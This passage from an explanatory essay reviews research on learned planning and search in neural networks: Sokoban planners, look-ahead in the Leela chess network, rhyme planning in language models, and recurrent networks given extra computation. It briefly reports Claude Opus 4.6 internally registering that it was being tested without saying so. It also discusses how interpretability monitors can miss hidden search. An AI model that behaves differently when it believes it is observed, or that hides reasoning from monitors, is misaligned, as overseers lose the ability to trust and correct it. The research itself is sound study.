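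If the network had only memorized typical levels, unusual ones should disrupt its plans. Bush and colleagues tested this with several kinds of unusual levels. When they removed the player from the board, the network still planned routes from boxes to targets, even though nobody could push the boxes. In some of these levels, the plan disappeared after many steps, which they couldn't explain. The network also made plans for levels with five or six boxes, although it had trained only on levels with four.

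The network was less reliable when the board changed during play. In five examples where a new wall blocked the planned route, it found another way round. When the experimenters removed a wall and opened a shorter route, the network switched in three examples but kept the old route in two. Bush and colleagues suggested that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching for better ones.

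The method works less well on boards larger than those used in training. The network's output stage accepts only boards of the original size, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it in 2024 with small probes that read the next move from the network's memory. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels larger than the training boards in both dimensions, including one that took 128 thinking steps. It solved 221 of 486 levels no larger than the training boards, drawn from the same collections.

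The network solved every level made of a long zigzag corridor up to 15 by 15 squares and none from 16 by 16 upward, no matter how many thinking steps it had. According to the 2025 analysis, this is because the numbers in the path channels fade as a route gets longer, so a route beyond a certain length disappears before its ends can meet. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. Stronger scaling could help on even larger boards, but it could also leave the plan stuck in a loop.

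### How much the memory matters

Networks without memory also form plans in Sokoban. In the ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, a probe that read all the layers predicted about 80 percent of box movements 50 steps ahead. The ResNet recomputes its plan on every move, and the plan does not improve as the level goes on. Bush and colleagues saw routes grow from layer to layer in their own ResNet, which had a working plan by its tenth layer in two of four example levels.

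Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, trained Sokoban networks with and without memory between moves. At each of three computation budgets, they gave both kinds approximately the same computation per move and varied how they divided it between more layers and wider ones. The networks with memory scored higher at all three budgets and did best with two to four layers. Those without memory needed more layers, and at the largest budget they were still improving at 16 layers.

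Probes like those of Bush and colleagues suggest that so few layers were enough because the network could continue planning over several moves. At the start of a level, a network with four layers had a more complete plan than one with two, but the smaller network caught up over the next few moves, and the two performed almost equally well. Limiting the number of layers per move may therefore only delay the plan, as long as the network can remember its unfinished work.

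### Does this count as search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from running a search. A plan is a sequence of future actions. A search generates several possible plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes, and selects the one with the highest value. They were confident that the network has a plan and that its moves depend on it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search, because they found no rival plans stored at the same time and no separate value for each plan. The number of thinking steps the network needed for a level also had little relation to how much work A*, a standard search algorithm, needed to solve it.

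The 2025 paper, which shares several authors with the first, reaches a different conclusion. It describes competing routes that are active at the same time and a mechanism that chooses between them. It treats the strength of a route's activation as a kind of value, and presents the network as a mesa-optimizer.

That value is crude. In one test, the experimenters gave the network two partly built routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. It chose the longer route, although every extra move lowers the score. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network normally takes short routes because they join up sooner, without comparing their lengths. Its objective therefore differs slightly from the reward it was trained on, though the difference is harmless here.

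The network scores competing route segments and chooses among them, which counts as internal search, but there is no good evidence that it compares complete solutions to a level. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't explain what determines when it switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan. In one simple level, the network keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target.

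People who expect training to produce internal search can cite this network, which has 1.29 million parameters and nine layers of computation per move. It learned to plan early in training, although it was not explicitly trained to do so. It also plays better when given more time to compute, which a designer who relies on a fixed compute budget would want to avoid.

These findings are consistent with Vendrov's position. Sokoban levels are much like the random mazes he had named as a likely exception, and he thought the argument from reusable search required a recurrent network, which the DRC is. Even so, the network is not very search-like by his standard, since it extends a few routes and drops the bad ones. The experiments also don't show that planning was the best use of the computation budget, because nobody has built the best possible set of Sokoban heuristics for the same budget.

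The planner's parts are specific to Sokoban. Its channels represent pushing a box or moving the player in one of four directions, and its weights encode what happens to a box on a grid. The architecture encouraged this by giving every square its own place in memory. Nothing in the network suggests that it could handle a problem without boxes, walls and targets. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in a DRC trained on a simplified version of Pac-Man, but that game is also played on a grid, and they left open whether a generic network could learn to plan in a generic environment.

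## Look-ahead in chess and language networks with a fixed number of layers

A transformer that plays chess one position at a time can't carry an unfinished plan from one move to the next, as the Sokoban network could, so any look-ahead must fit into a single pass through its layers. Vendrov thought the argument from reusable search didn't apply to networks like this.

Researchers have tested for look-ahead mainly in the network inside Leela Chess Zero, with the engine's usual search switched off. The network takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess with one pass per move.

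### Puzzles that need look-ahead

A network can play many chess positions well using heuristics alone, so for *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues needed positions where heuristics would probably fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a best line of play for both sides that is at least three half-moves long. They discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve. They also discarded those that Leela itself got wrong, because they wouldn't have known which line to look for inside the network. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

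In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Sacrifices like this are common in the final set. In 83 percent of its puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47 percent in the original collection. The results therefore come from unusually sharp positions, and Jenner and colleagues did not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

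### Swapping activity between two positions

At every layer, Leela stores a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. If the network looks ahead in the example, the numbers for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, even though the knight isn't going to h4.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They ran Leela on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, for instance with one piece added or removed. They then reran the original puzzle, replacing the activity on one square at one layer with the activity from the altered version. If the correct move became less likely, that square had held information the choice depended on. They picked alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network, so that the test would target whatever Leela does that the weaker network doesn't.

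The researchers measured the effects in log odds. The odds of a move are its probability divided by the probability of playing anything else, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Replacing the activity on the square of the third half-move, at layer 10, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. This divides the odds by about 6.6, which would take a move from 50 percent to 13 percent. For comparison, the largest effect among 61 squares with no obvious role in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

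They also found a route for this information. An attention head is a part of a transformer that carries information between positions in the input, which in Leela are squares. One head often carries information from the square of the third half-move back to the square of the first. Setting this connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections all at once had a much smaller effect.

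Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third half-move's square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles they tested. This suggests that the network uses these heads to compute what the piece would do after reaching that square.

A probe could also read the future move directly, identifying the square of the third half-move with 92 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 percent on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe was not just computing the move from the position.

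Leela can look further ahead than this, but less reliably. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that patching the square of the fifth half-move had a noticeable effect in most kinds of puzzle. Probes for the seventh half-move did poorly, though better than on a random network, and Cruz thought seven half-moves was near the limit. Seven half-moves cover the player's next four moves and the opponent's three replies.

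### Following one line and comparing several

Following one promising line is look-ahead, but an internal search must also score alternatives and choose among them. Jenner and colleagues tested only single lines and listed this as a limitation.

Cruz studied 609 puzzles in which Leela gave roughly equal probability to two first moves, each with its own follow-up. Patching the square of one move's follow-up often made Leela more likely to play the other first move. Leela's choice between the two moves therefore depends partly on what would happen after each.

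This counts as internal search by a modest standard, since the network assesses two continuations and picks one. But the evidence that it compares them directly is weaker than it looks, because the probabilities of all the legal moves must add up to 1. Anything that weakens one line therefore makes the other more likely, even if the network assesses each separately.

A chess search also has to consider how the opponent might reply. Patching showed no significant direct role for the opponent's moves, although Cruz's probes could read some information about them. Jenner and colleagues suggested that the replies in their puzzles might be too obvious to matter. Neither study found Leela testing several replies to a move and rejecting the move after finding a good reply, which would be like the Sokoban network abandoning a route that runs into a wall.

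### Patterns that span several moves

In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), the LessWrong contributor p.b. argued that Leela might have learned patterns that span several moves instead of a look-ahead algorithm. For example, it might recognize a type of knight sacrifice that lets a rook give mate on the edge of the board. Such a pattern would work only if the rook could reach h4, so patching h4 would make the knight move less likely whether the network had memorized the pattern or calculated the line. The two explanations predict different results in unfamiliar positions, where a general algorithm should still work but a stored pattern might not.

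To look for this difference, p.b. used composed chess problems, which tend to look unlike positions from real games. Out of 193,704 problems from the website of a German association of problem composers, 1,895 had ordinary rules and exactly one winning move. Leela found the right first move in slightly more than half of them. The network also estimates each side's chances of winning, and p.b. used this second output to check whether Leela had seen why the move won:

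- A player who calculates finds longer mates harder. Leela solved longer mates more often than short ones.
- A player who has found a forced mate should be almost certain of winning. Leela's estimate averaged around 40 percent on the mates it solved, whatever their length, and around 30 percent on those it missed.
- When the winning side was far behind in material, the estimate dropped to about zero, even in problems where Leela had chosen the winning move.

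p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation could not account for a substantial part of Leela's strength, but accepted that the network might combine pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead.

A member of Jenner's team replied that many of these problems were probably too hard for Leela, so it sometimes got the first move right only because the winning move happened to look natural. The original study had tried to exclude such cases by discarding puzzles that the weaker network solved. p.b. had considered the same filter, but expected critics to object that it selected positions transformers are bad at.

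The two sides disagreed less than the titles of their work suggest. The reply accepted that look-ahead might account for only a small part of Leela's strength and that most of the network's parameters probably store knowledge and patterns. p.b.'s tests also rely on the network's estimate of its chance of winning, which comes from a separate output and may not use everything that affects the choice of move.

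Cruz found some evidence for a more general mechanism. The head that carries information back from the third half-move also carries it back from the fifth in some puzzles. It seems to respond to the pattern of squares the pieces move to, regardless of how far ahead those moves are. But Cruz could not determine whether Leela was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

### Correct moves that later layers discard

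In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out, for each layer, which move Leela would play if it stopped there. They then held a tournament between these cut-off versions.

| Layers used | Rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 351 |
| 1 | 609 |
| 6 | 993 |
| 11 | 1082 |
| 12 | 1117 |
| 13 | 1356 |
| 14 | 1670 |
| 15 | 2268 |

The last three layers add more than half of the final rating. The table probably understates how well a smaller network could play, because Leela's training never required the earlier layers to choose a move by themselves.

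In some puzzles, a middle layer favours the correct move but the final layer chooses another. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using almost the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only puzzles in which the network favoured the rest of the winning line when given the later positions. Of the forgotten puzzles, 45.6 percent end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

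Look-ahead still works in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments and found that the square of the third half-move again had an unusually large effect. Probes identified the move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles. In one mate-in-two position, Leela gave the correct move a probability of 5.8 percent. Cutting the single connection that carries information back from the third half-move lowered this to 1.0 percent, so look-ahead was supporting the correct move even though Leela played a different one.

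The correct move involved a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3 percent Leela replaced the solution with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favoured safe play, such as protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats. To test whether this was why Leela dropped the correct moves, they shifted the activity in the second-to-last layer in a direction that gave the opponent's threats less weight. Leela then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

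On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the success rate from 88.6 to 92.4 percent. With the strength of change that worked best overall, Leela newly solved 519 puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. It also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles for which no layer had previously found the answer. Part of the improvement may therefore come from bolder play, which suits puzzles full of sacrifices, rather than from recovering solutions the network had already found. Random changes of the same kind helped much less, so caution does seem to be a large part of the explanation.

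The training objective doesn't explain the mistakes. Leela learns to match the results of a search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move an average weight of 93.1 percent, so training on these positions would have favoured the solution. Caution presumably works well in ordinary games, and the network also applies it in rare positions where it is wrong.

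A network combines contributions from many parts before it chooses a move, so finding an algorithm inside it isn't enough to predict its choice. Suppose a sacrifice and a quiet move start out equally likely. Look-ahead adds 2 to the log odds of the sacrifice, and caution subtracts 3. The sacrifice ends up with a probability of 27 percent, so the network plays the quiet move. Without look-ahead, the probability would be 5 percent. A researcher would correctly find that look-ahead affects the output, but would be wrong to predict the sacrifice.

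A designer who selects programs only by their results may underestimate what a network can work out. A small later change might raise the network's performance without adding any new search.

### What search adds to a strong single pass

A few months before the first look-ahead results, Ruoss and colleagues presented their chess network in a paper then titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. The title means only that the code around the network does no search. Jenner and colleagues pointed out that the network resembles Leela in design and strength, so it may also look ahead internally.

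Like that network, the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from the results of searches. In its case, an earlier network had guided the searches. Training compressed these results into a single pass, apparently as a large store of patterns and a few half-moves of look-ahead.

In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela's rating was 566 points higher with 400 search simulations per move than with a single pass. If each simulation takes about as much computation as one pass, external search adds roughly 65 rating points for every doubling of computation. A good set of heuristics provides most of the strength with little computation, and search can add more if the user has computation to spare.

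Sandmann and colleagues found that the full engine solves forgotten puzzles when it has enough time to search, but that the final layer's more cautious move preferences make it search longer than the second-to-last layer's would. On puzzles the network already solves, the final layer makes the search more efficient. In 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's estimated chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. Even a search one half-move deep, which compares the positions after each move, would therefore usually have ranked the solution above Leela's choice.

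### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

A language model makes one pass for each word or part of a word it writes. To rhyme two lines, it could improvise the second line and look for a rhyme at the end, or pick the rhyme first and write towards it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic investigated which method Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's small commercial model, uses.

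The researchers built a more readable substitute for parts of the model. It consists of 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognizable concept, such as a particular word. They used this substitute to trace how the model arrived at an output, then checked their explanation by strengthening or weakening features in the original model.

In the main example, the first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ended with "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features also activated features for comparisons, which made the word "like" more probable several words before the end. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model used wording that led to "habit" instead.

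These changes had an effect only when the researchers made them at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green" there, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70 percent of cases. One altered line about stacked boxes of books described the shelves as "vibrant and green".

The model therefore chose an ending in advance and used it to shape the words before it. This is planning, but there is little sign of search. Two possible rhymes were active at once, but the experiment doesn't show that the model worked out a line for each and compared them. The word "carrot" may simply have activated "rabbit" more strongly than "habit". Lindsey and colleagues also found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan its rhymes, or their features missed some of the plans.

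### Planning in smaller language models

Being able to predict a model's later words from its internal activity isn't enough to show planning. If a model writes "0, 2, 4, 6", its later numbers are predictable, but it only needs to add 2 each time. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular later word (forward planning) and also causes it to write words that prepare for that word (backward planning). *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar causal test to distinguish planning from improvisation.

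Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, a model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because "accountant" comes after it. When "an" was correct, the two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" more than 80 percent of the time.

The larger models had features for the upcoming word, such as "accountant", that affected the choice between "a" and "an". Switching these features off made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying their activity by five made them better. Increasing the activity also helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often failed the task. These models had some of the mechanisms for planning but didn't activate them reliably.

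Choosing an article requires planning only one word ahead. The same models planned much less when writing rhyming couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a proper rhyme about 60 percent of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen changed its rhyme features at the end of the first line, the second line ended with the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. But the earlier words in the altered lines set up the new rhyme no better than those in the original lines did. The model typically started the second line without much of a plan, then looked back near the end for the sound it had to match.

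*What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning in a wider range of models, 23 in all, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It counts a representation of the rhyme's sound at the end of the first line as forward planning, even if the model has not chosen a particular word. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, also found that probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of models. But when they patched that activity, only Gemma-3-27B relied on it, while the other models kept using the rhyming word from the first line. A plan that probes can read may therefore have almost no effect on what a model writes.

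Hanna and Ameisen suggested that planning is hard to learn, so models develop it only after exhausting simpler ways to improve. They found separate mechanisms for different tasks and no general planner, which fits Vendrov's expectation that gradient descent produces a collection of heuristics. But planning increased with model size, so larger models may run out of simpler ways to improve.

The training method may also affect how much a model plans. In ordinary language training, a model predicts each next word of an existing text. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the text supplies "an" and the model continues from there. A model that trains on its own output has to continue from its mistakes, and Hanna and Ameisen thought this might put more pressure on it to plan.

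### How far researchers can rule search out

Finding look-ahead in a network is easier than showing that the network has none. Jenner and colleagues knew the winning line in every puzzle, so they knew which squares to examine. They noted that look-ahead along other lines would have been hard to demonstrate. Different methods also miss different things. Patching gave no conclusive evidence that Leela uses the opponent's moves, although probes could read them. Ma and Rui's probes detected rhymes that most models barely used.

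Suppose a designer tests a chess network on 1,000 random positions and finds no search. If her test always detects search when it occurs, she can be 95 percent confident that the network searches in fewer than about 0.3 percent of such positions. If the test detects only one in ten occurrences, the limit rises to about 3 percent. A search that runs in 3 percent of positions could still decide many games, and the result doesn't apply to kinds of positions she didn't sample.

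A complete account of how the network works would avoid this problem, but researchers are far from having one for large models. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses on work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues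 (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

Newer tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which one model describes the activity in words and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. The method helped Anthropic find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented that it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output. But training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful explanations, so a description that leaves out search is weak evidence that no search took place. Lindsey wrote that tools of this general kind already support Anthropic's monitoring but aren't yet reliable enough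 to be its main line of defence.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If this is right, inspecting a network thoroughly would be more realistic, but a list of what each neuron responds to still wouldn't reveal every search. Leela's look-ahead, for example, depends partly on information moving between squares, and in some puzzles a single connection accounts for much of the effect.

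For now, designers can limit a network's look-ahead more reliably through its architecture than by inspecting its contents, because a fixed number of layers and no memory between moves also limit look-ahead that nobody has found.

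## Whether a search learned under one time limit improves with more time

A faster computer only makes a fixed-depth network answer sooner, but other programs can use the extra speed to do more computation before the deadline. In Russell and Subramanian's notation, *k*M is machine M made *k* times faster. A program's scaling is how its score V(*l*, *k*M, E) changes as *k* grows, while the program, the tasks and the deadlines stay the same. Ten seconds on a machine ten times faster allow as much computation as 100 seconds on the original.

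| Kind of program | Example | On a machine ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Does a fixed amount of work | a fixed-depth network | same move, ten times sooner |
| Loops a set number of times | a recurrent network with three rounds per move | same move, ten times sooner, unless someone raises the number |
| Loops until the deadline | Stockfish | about ten times as many positions searched, and usually a better move |

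Only a program that loops until the deadline improves with more time without anyone changing it. If a program runs a set number of loops, the machine's owner can raise that number, but the result may get better or worse. The Sokoban network improved with a few thinking steps and got slightly worse with more than 16.

A program that does a fixed amount of work can still score higher on a faster machine if points are deducted for running time. Suppose the program's decisions have a quality of 0.7, it takes 7 seconds, and it loses 0.05 for every second it runs. It scores 0.35 on the original machine and 0.665 on one ten times faster. But its score can never exceed 0.7, because its decisions don't improve.

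### How much further a faster machine can look

If every position has 10 legal moves, looking *d* half-moves ahead means scoring 10^*d* final positions. A program that can score a million positions before the deadline can look 6 half-moves ahead, and one that can score ten million can look 7 ahead. In general, with *b* moves per position, a machine *k* times faster lets the program look log *k* / log *b* half-moves further ahead.

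Alpha-beta pruning can at most double this gain. Suppose a program has found one move that keeps its queen safe, and then finds that a second move lets the opponent win the queen for nothing. It can drop the second move without checking the opponent's other replies. If the program always examines the best moves first, it needs to score only about 10^(*d*/2) positions.

| Positions scored | Depth without pruning | Depth with perfect alpha-beta pruning |
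|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6 | about 12 |
| 10 million | 7 | about 14 |
| 100 million | 8 | about 16 |

Stockfish gains far more depth than this because it also discards moves that look unpromising. According to Stockfish's *Useful data* page, version 17 searched about 631,000 positions to reach a depth of 20 and 6.3 million to reach a depth of 30. Searching ten times as many positions therefore added ten half-moves of depth, although Stockfish examines most lines to much less than the stated depth.

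Beyond a depth of about 8, extra half-moves generally add less and less. Stockfish searching to depth 8 was 191 rating points stronger than at depth 7, which means it would score about 75 percent against it. At depth 18 it was only 52 points stronger than at depth 17, or about 57 percent. But the gain from a much faster machine is still large. When Stockfish played itself with 480 seconds per game against 60, plus a little extra time per move for both sides, the side with eight times as much time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5, a gain of about 218 points.

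### A program for every deadline

Russell and Subramanian also studied programs that work well on machines of different speeds. They started from a weaker standard than bounded optimality, which they called asymptotic bounded optimality. In its simpler version, a program *l* meets this standard on machine M if there is some constant *k* such that, for every program *l′* that M can run:

V(*l*, kM, E) ≥ V(*l′*, M, E)

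The program needs only a faster machine to match the best program on the original machine. The other version uses each program's worst case, its lowest score on tasks of a given complexity, and requires the same *k* to be enough for all tasks above some level of complexity. This follows computer scientists' usual practice of ignoring constant factors when they compare algorithms.

The standard doesn't guarantee that a program performs better with more speed, because it compares the program on the fast machine with other programs on the slow one. In the simpler version, a bounded-optimal program always meets the standard with *k* = 1, even if it does a fixed amount of work and would gain nothing from extra speed.

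Russell and Subramanian's universal program uses extra time by running a series of programs, each of which is best for a known deadline. Each deadline is twice as long as the one before (1 second, 2 seconds, 4 seconds and so on). When time runs out, the universal program returns the best answer from the runs that have finished.

The universal program needs a machine at most four times faster to match a program built for any particular deadline. If the deadline is 5 seconds, the first run that is long enough takes 8 seconds, and the runs through that one take 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds in total. A machine four times faster completes them in 3.75 seconds. For any deadline *t*, the first run that is long enough takes less than 2*t*, and the runs through that one take less than 4*t* in total.

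In the mail-sorting simulation, the universal program, running on a machine four times faster, sorted more letters and sorted them more accurately than programs tailored to each arrival rate did on the original machine. It needed a signal when time was up. If each second instead lowers the value of the result, the program also needs a target quality at which to stop.

A contest with one known deadline can select against the universal program. The three procedures from the fixed-deadline theorem have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds to run. With 6 seconds available, the universal program runs the two-second procedure twice and then starts the seven-second one, which it can't finish. It scores 0.2, while the five-second procedure alone scores 0.5. The universal program would win on a machine four times faster, but the designer's contest doesn't test programs on faster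 machines.

This disadvantage shrinks when the later runs are much longer than the earlier ones. Stockfish searches to depth 1, then depth 2, and so on. With 10 moves per position and no pruning, the searches to depths 1 through 5 add about 111,000 positions to the million at depth 6, or 11 percent. The shallow searches also help the program order the moves in deeper searches, which can save more time than the shallow searches take. A program that loops until the deadline can therefore win a contest held at a single time limit.

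Russell and Subramanian speculated that good designs should stay good over fairly wide variations in machine speed, except on machines so small that a slight change in speed alters the best design, or powerful enough to compute perfect decisions. If they are right, the best program for a slow computer will often be a good design for a much faster one. They offered no proof, and their own example is evidence against the idea, since the best procedure changes between 4, 6 and 8 seconds. But those procedures are black boxes with fixed run times, whereas a search can keep the same design and run for longer.

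### Puzzle networks that run for longer than in training

A chess engine keeps searching until time runs out because a programmer wrote it to, but a network trained with a fixed number of rounds of computation was never trained to do anything useful after the last one. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when such a network runs for longer. They trained recurrent networks on easy problems with a fixed number of rounds, then gave them harder problems and more rounds without changing their weights.

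One task was to find the shortest path through a maze. The networks trained on 9-by-9 mazes, using 20 rounds of four layers each. They solved about half of a set of 13-by-13 mazes with the same 20 rounds, and over 70 percent with 5 more.

In another task, the network was given a string of zeros and ones and had to output, for each position, whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. Networks trained on 32-digit strings for about 10 rounds solved around 30 percent of 40-digit strings with the same number of rounds, but over 90 percent with more. Ordinary networks, which have separate weights for every layer, were tested with up to 528 layers, and the best of them solved 53 percent.

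Chess puzzles gave smaller gains. The networks trained on 600,000 puzzles with difficulty ratings below 1,385 and then attempted 100,000 harder ones, where extra rounds modestly increased the number they solved. In one puzzle, the network's output after 15 rounds favoured a queen check and several moves by the same rook, and later rounds narrowed this to a single rook move. This looks like a choice among candidate moves, although Schwarzschild and colleagues found it hard to tell what algorithm the network was running.

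The networks already solved more than 97 percent of new string and maze problems that were as easy as those in training, and extra rounds slightly lowered their accuracy. A designer who gave her program extra time only on problems like these would conclude that running longer does not help it, although the same program might solve much harder problems with that time.

### Overthinking

These networks improved for a while and then got worse. A network could solve a problem and then lose the solution after many more rounds. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) called this overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. Schwarzschild and colleagues had partly hidden the problem by taking each answer from the round in which the network was most confident.

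Bansal and colleagues traced overthinking to two features of the original design and changed both. First, the network received the problem only once, at the start, so small errors in its memory could gradually erase the problem. They gave it a fresh copy of the problem in every round, a change they called recall.

Second, training always judged the answer after the same number of rounds, so the network could learn steps that worked only in, say, round five. They changed this as follows:

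1. Run the network for a random number of rounds.
2. Treat whatever is in its memory as a new starting point.
3. Run it for another random number of rounds, keeping the total to 30 or fewer.
4. Adjust the weights to improve the answer, counting only the second set of rounds.

This trains the network to improve a partial answer at any stage, without relying on how many rounds have passed.

Networks trained with both changes on 32-digit strings solved 97 percent of 512-digit strings after about 200 rounds, while those trained without either change solved none. On 59-by-59 mazes, networks without recall failed, those with recall alone solved 83 percent, and those with both changes solved 97 percent. One network trained on 9-by-9 mazes with at most 30 rounds solved an 801-by-801 maze in 20,000 rounds. On chess puzzles, accuracy held steady with both changes but fell sharply after about 70 rounds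 in other versions.

The improved networks could also recover from interference. Bansal and colleagues let a network solve one maze, then replaced its memory with the memory from a different maze. The network with recall went back to solving the first maze. It also solved a maze again after they reset its memory to zero.

In a preliminary experiment described in an appendix, Bansal and colleagues penalized run time by making errors count more in later rounds, which rewards a network for finding the answer early. Networks trained this way solved 72 percent of the 512-digit strings, compared with 97 percent for the best method. They solved 94 percent of 33-by-33 mazes but none of the 59-by-59 ones. The penalty therefore limited the size of problem the learned procedure could solve, but the networks could still solve mazes with more than ten times the area of those in training.

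### Path independence

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, proposed a more general explanation of which networks can use extra rounds. They call a network path independent if, for a given problem, it always settles into the same behaviour, whatever its memory held at the start.

Repeating the rule "add 1, then halve" takes a starting value of 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and a starting value of 9 to 5, 3 and 2. Both sequences approach 1, so extra steps only bring the result closer to 1. Repeating the rule "add 1" never settles on a value, so the result depends on the starting value and the number of steps. A network that works like the second rule can give the right answer after 20 rounds and a wrong one after 21.

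Anil and colleagues measured path independence by running a network on one problem until it settled, then running it again on the same problem from the memory left by a different one. Their score is 1 if the two final states point in the same direction. They also searched for starting states that would lead the network to a different result. The table gives the results for two networks on 13-by-13 mazes.

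| Network | Path-independence score | Accuracy | Accuracy from the worst starting states found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path dependent | 0.32 | 87% | 0% |
| Path independent | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

Across many networks, those with higher path-independence scores tended to be more accurate when run for far more rounds than in training. To test whether path independence caused the higher accuracy, Anil and colleagues retrained 12 of the string networks. Starting half the training examples from random memory, or varying the number of rounds, made the networks more path independent and more accurate on longer strings. Penalizing path independence made them less path independent and less accurate on those strings.

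They also trained some very shallow networks, with only five layers of computation, that did poorly within that budget but reached perfect accuracy when run for many more rounds. A contest held at the short budget would probably reject such a network, but its low score would be a poor guide to how well it could do on a faster machine.

### What the maze networks had learned

A procedure can improve with more time without being a search. In the string task from *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, for instance, the network only has to keep a running count. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at the best maze networks from the two 2022 papers.

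The network from Bansal and colleagues solved every test maze up to 99 by 99 squares when it ran for 3,000 rounds. It seemed to have learned something close to dead-end filling, which blocks off every dead end, then every new dead end this creates, until only the route from start to finish remains. The network's output matched the method's on 98.8 percent of 143,000 test mazes. Dead-end filling solves bigger mazes when it runs for longer, but it isn't an internal search because it doesn't compare or score routes.

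Dead-end filling fails if a maze contains loops, since a loop has no dead end to fill. The network failed in the same way, leaving the loops in its answer, and running it for more than 30 rounds didn't help. Its accuracy on small mazes also fell from 100 to 72 percent when the starting square had more than one open neighbour, although true dead-end filling would have solved those mazes. Extra time helped with larger mazes of the familiar kind but didn't make up for a flaw in the procedure.

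Knutson and colleagues found that on some large mazes the network's memory kept alternating between two states, both of which gave the correct answer. A program that waited for its memory to stop changing before answering would never have answered on those mazes.

### Looped language models

Language models can use the same design. A looped transformer passes text through the same block of layers several times, and users can change the number of loops after training. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) cites 2025 work by Geiping and colleagues in which such models improved when run for more loops.

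More recent results, shown in the table for three models, are mixed. *SanSi* (2026) tests a decision-making model trained with either four or eight loops. *UpLoop* (2026) adds loops to an existing language model. *dLoop* (2026) describes a language model that revises its text over several rounds, and the table gives its scores on school mathematics problems.

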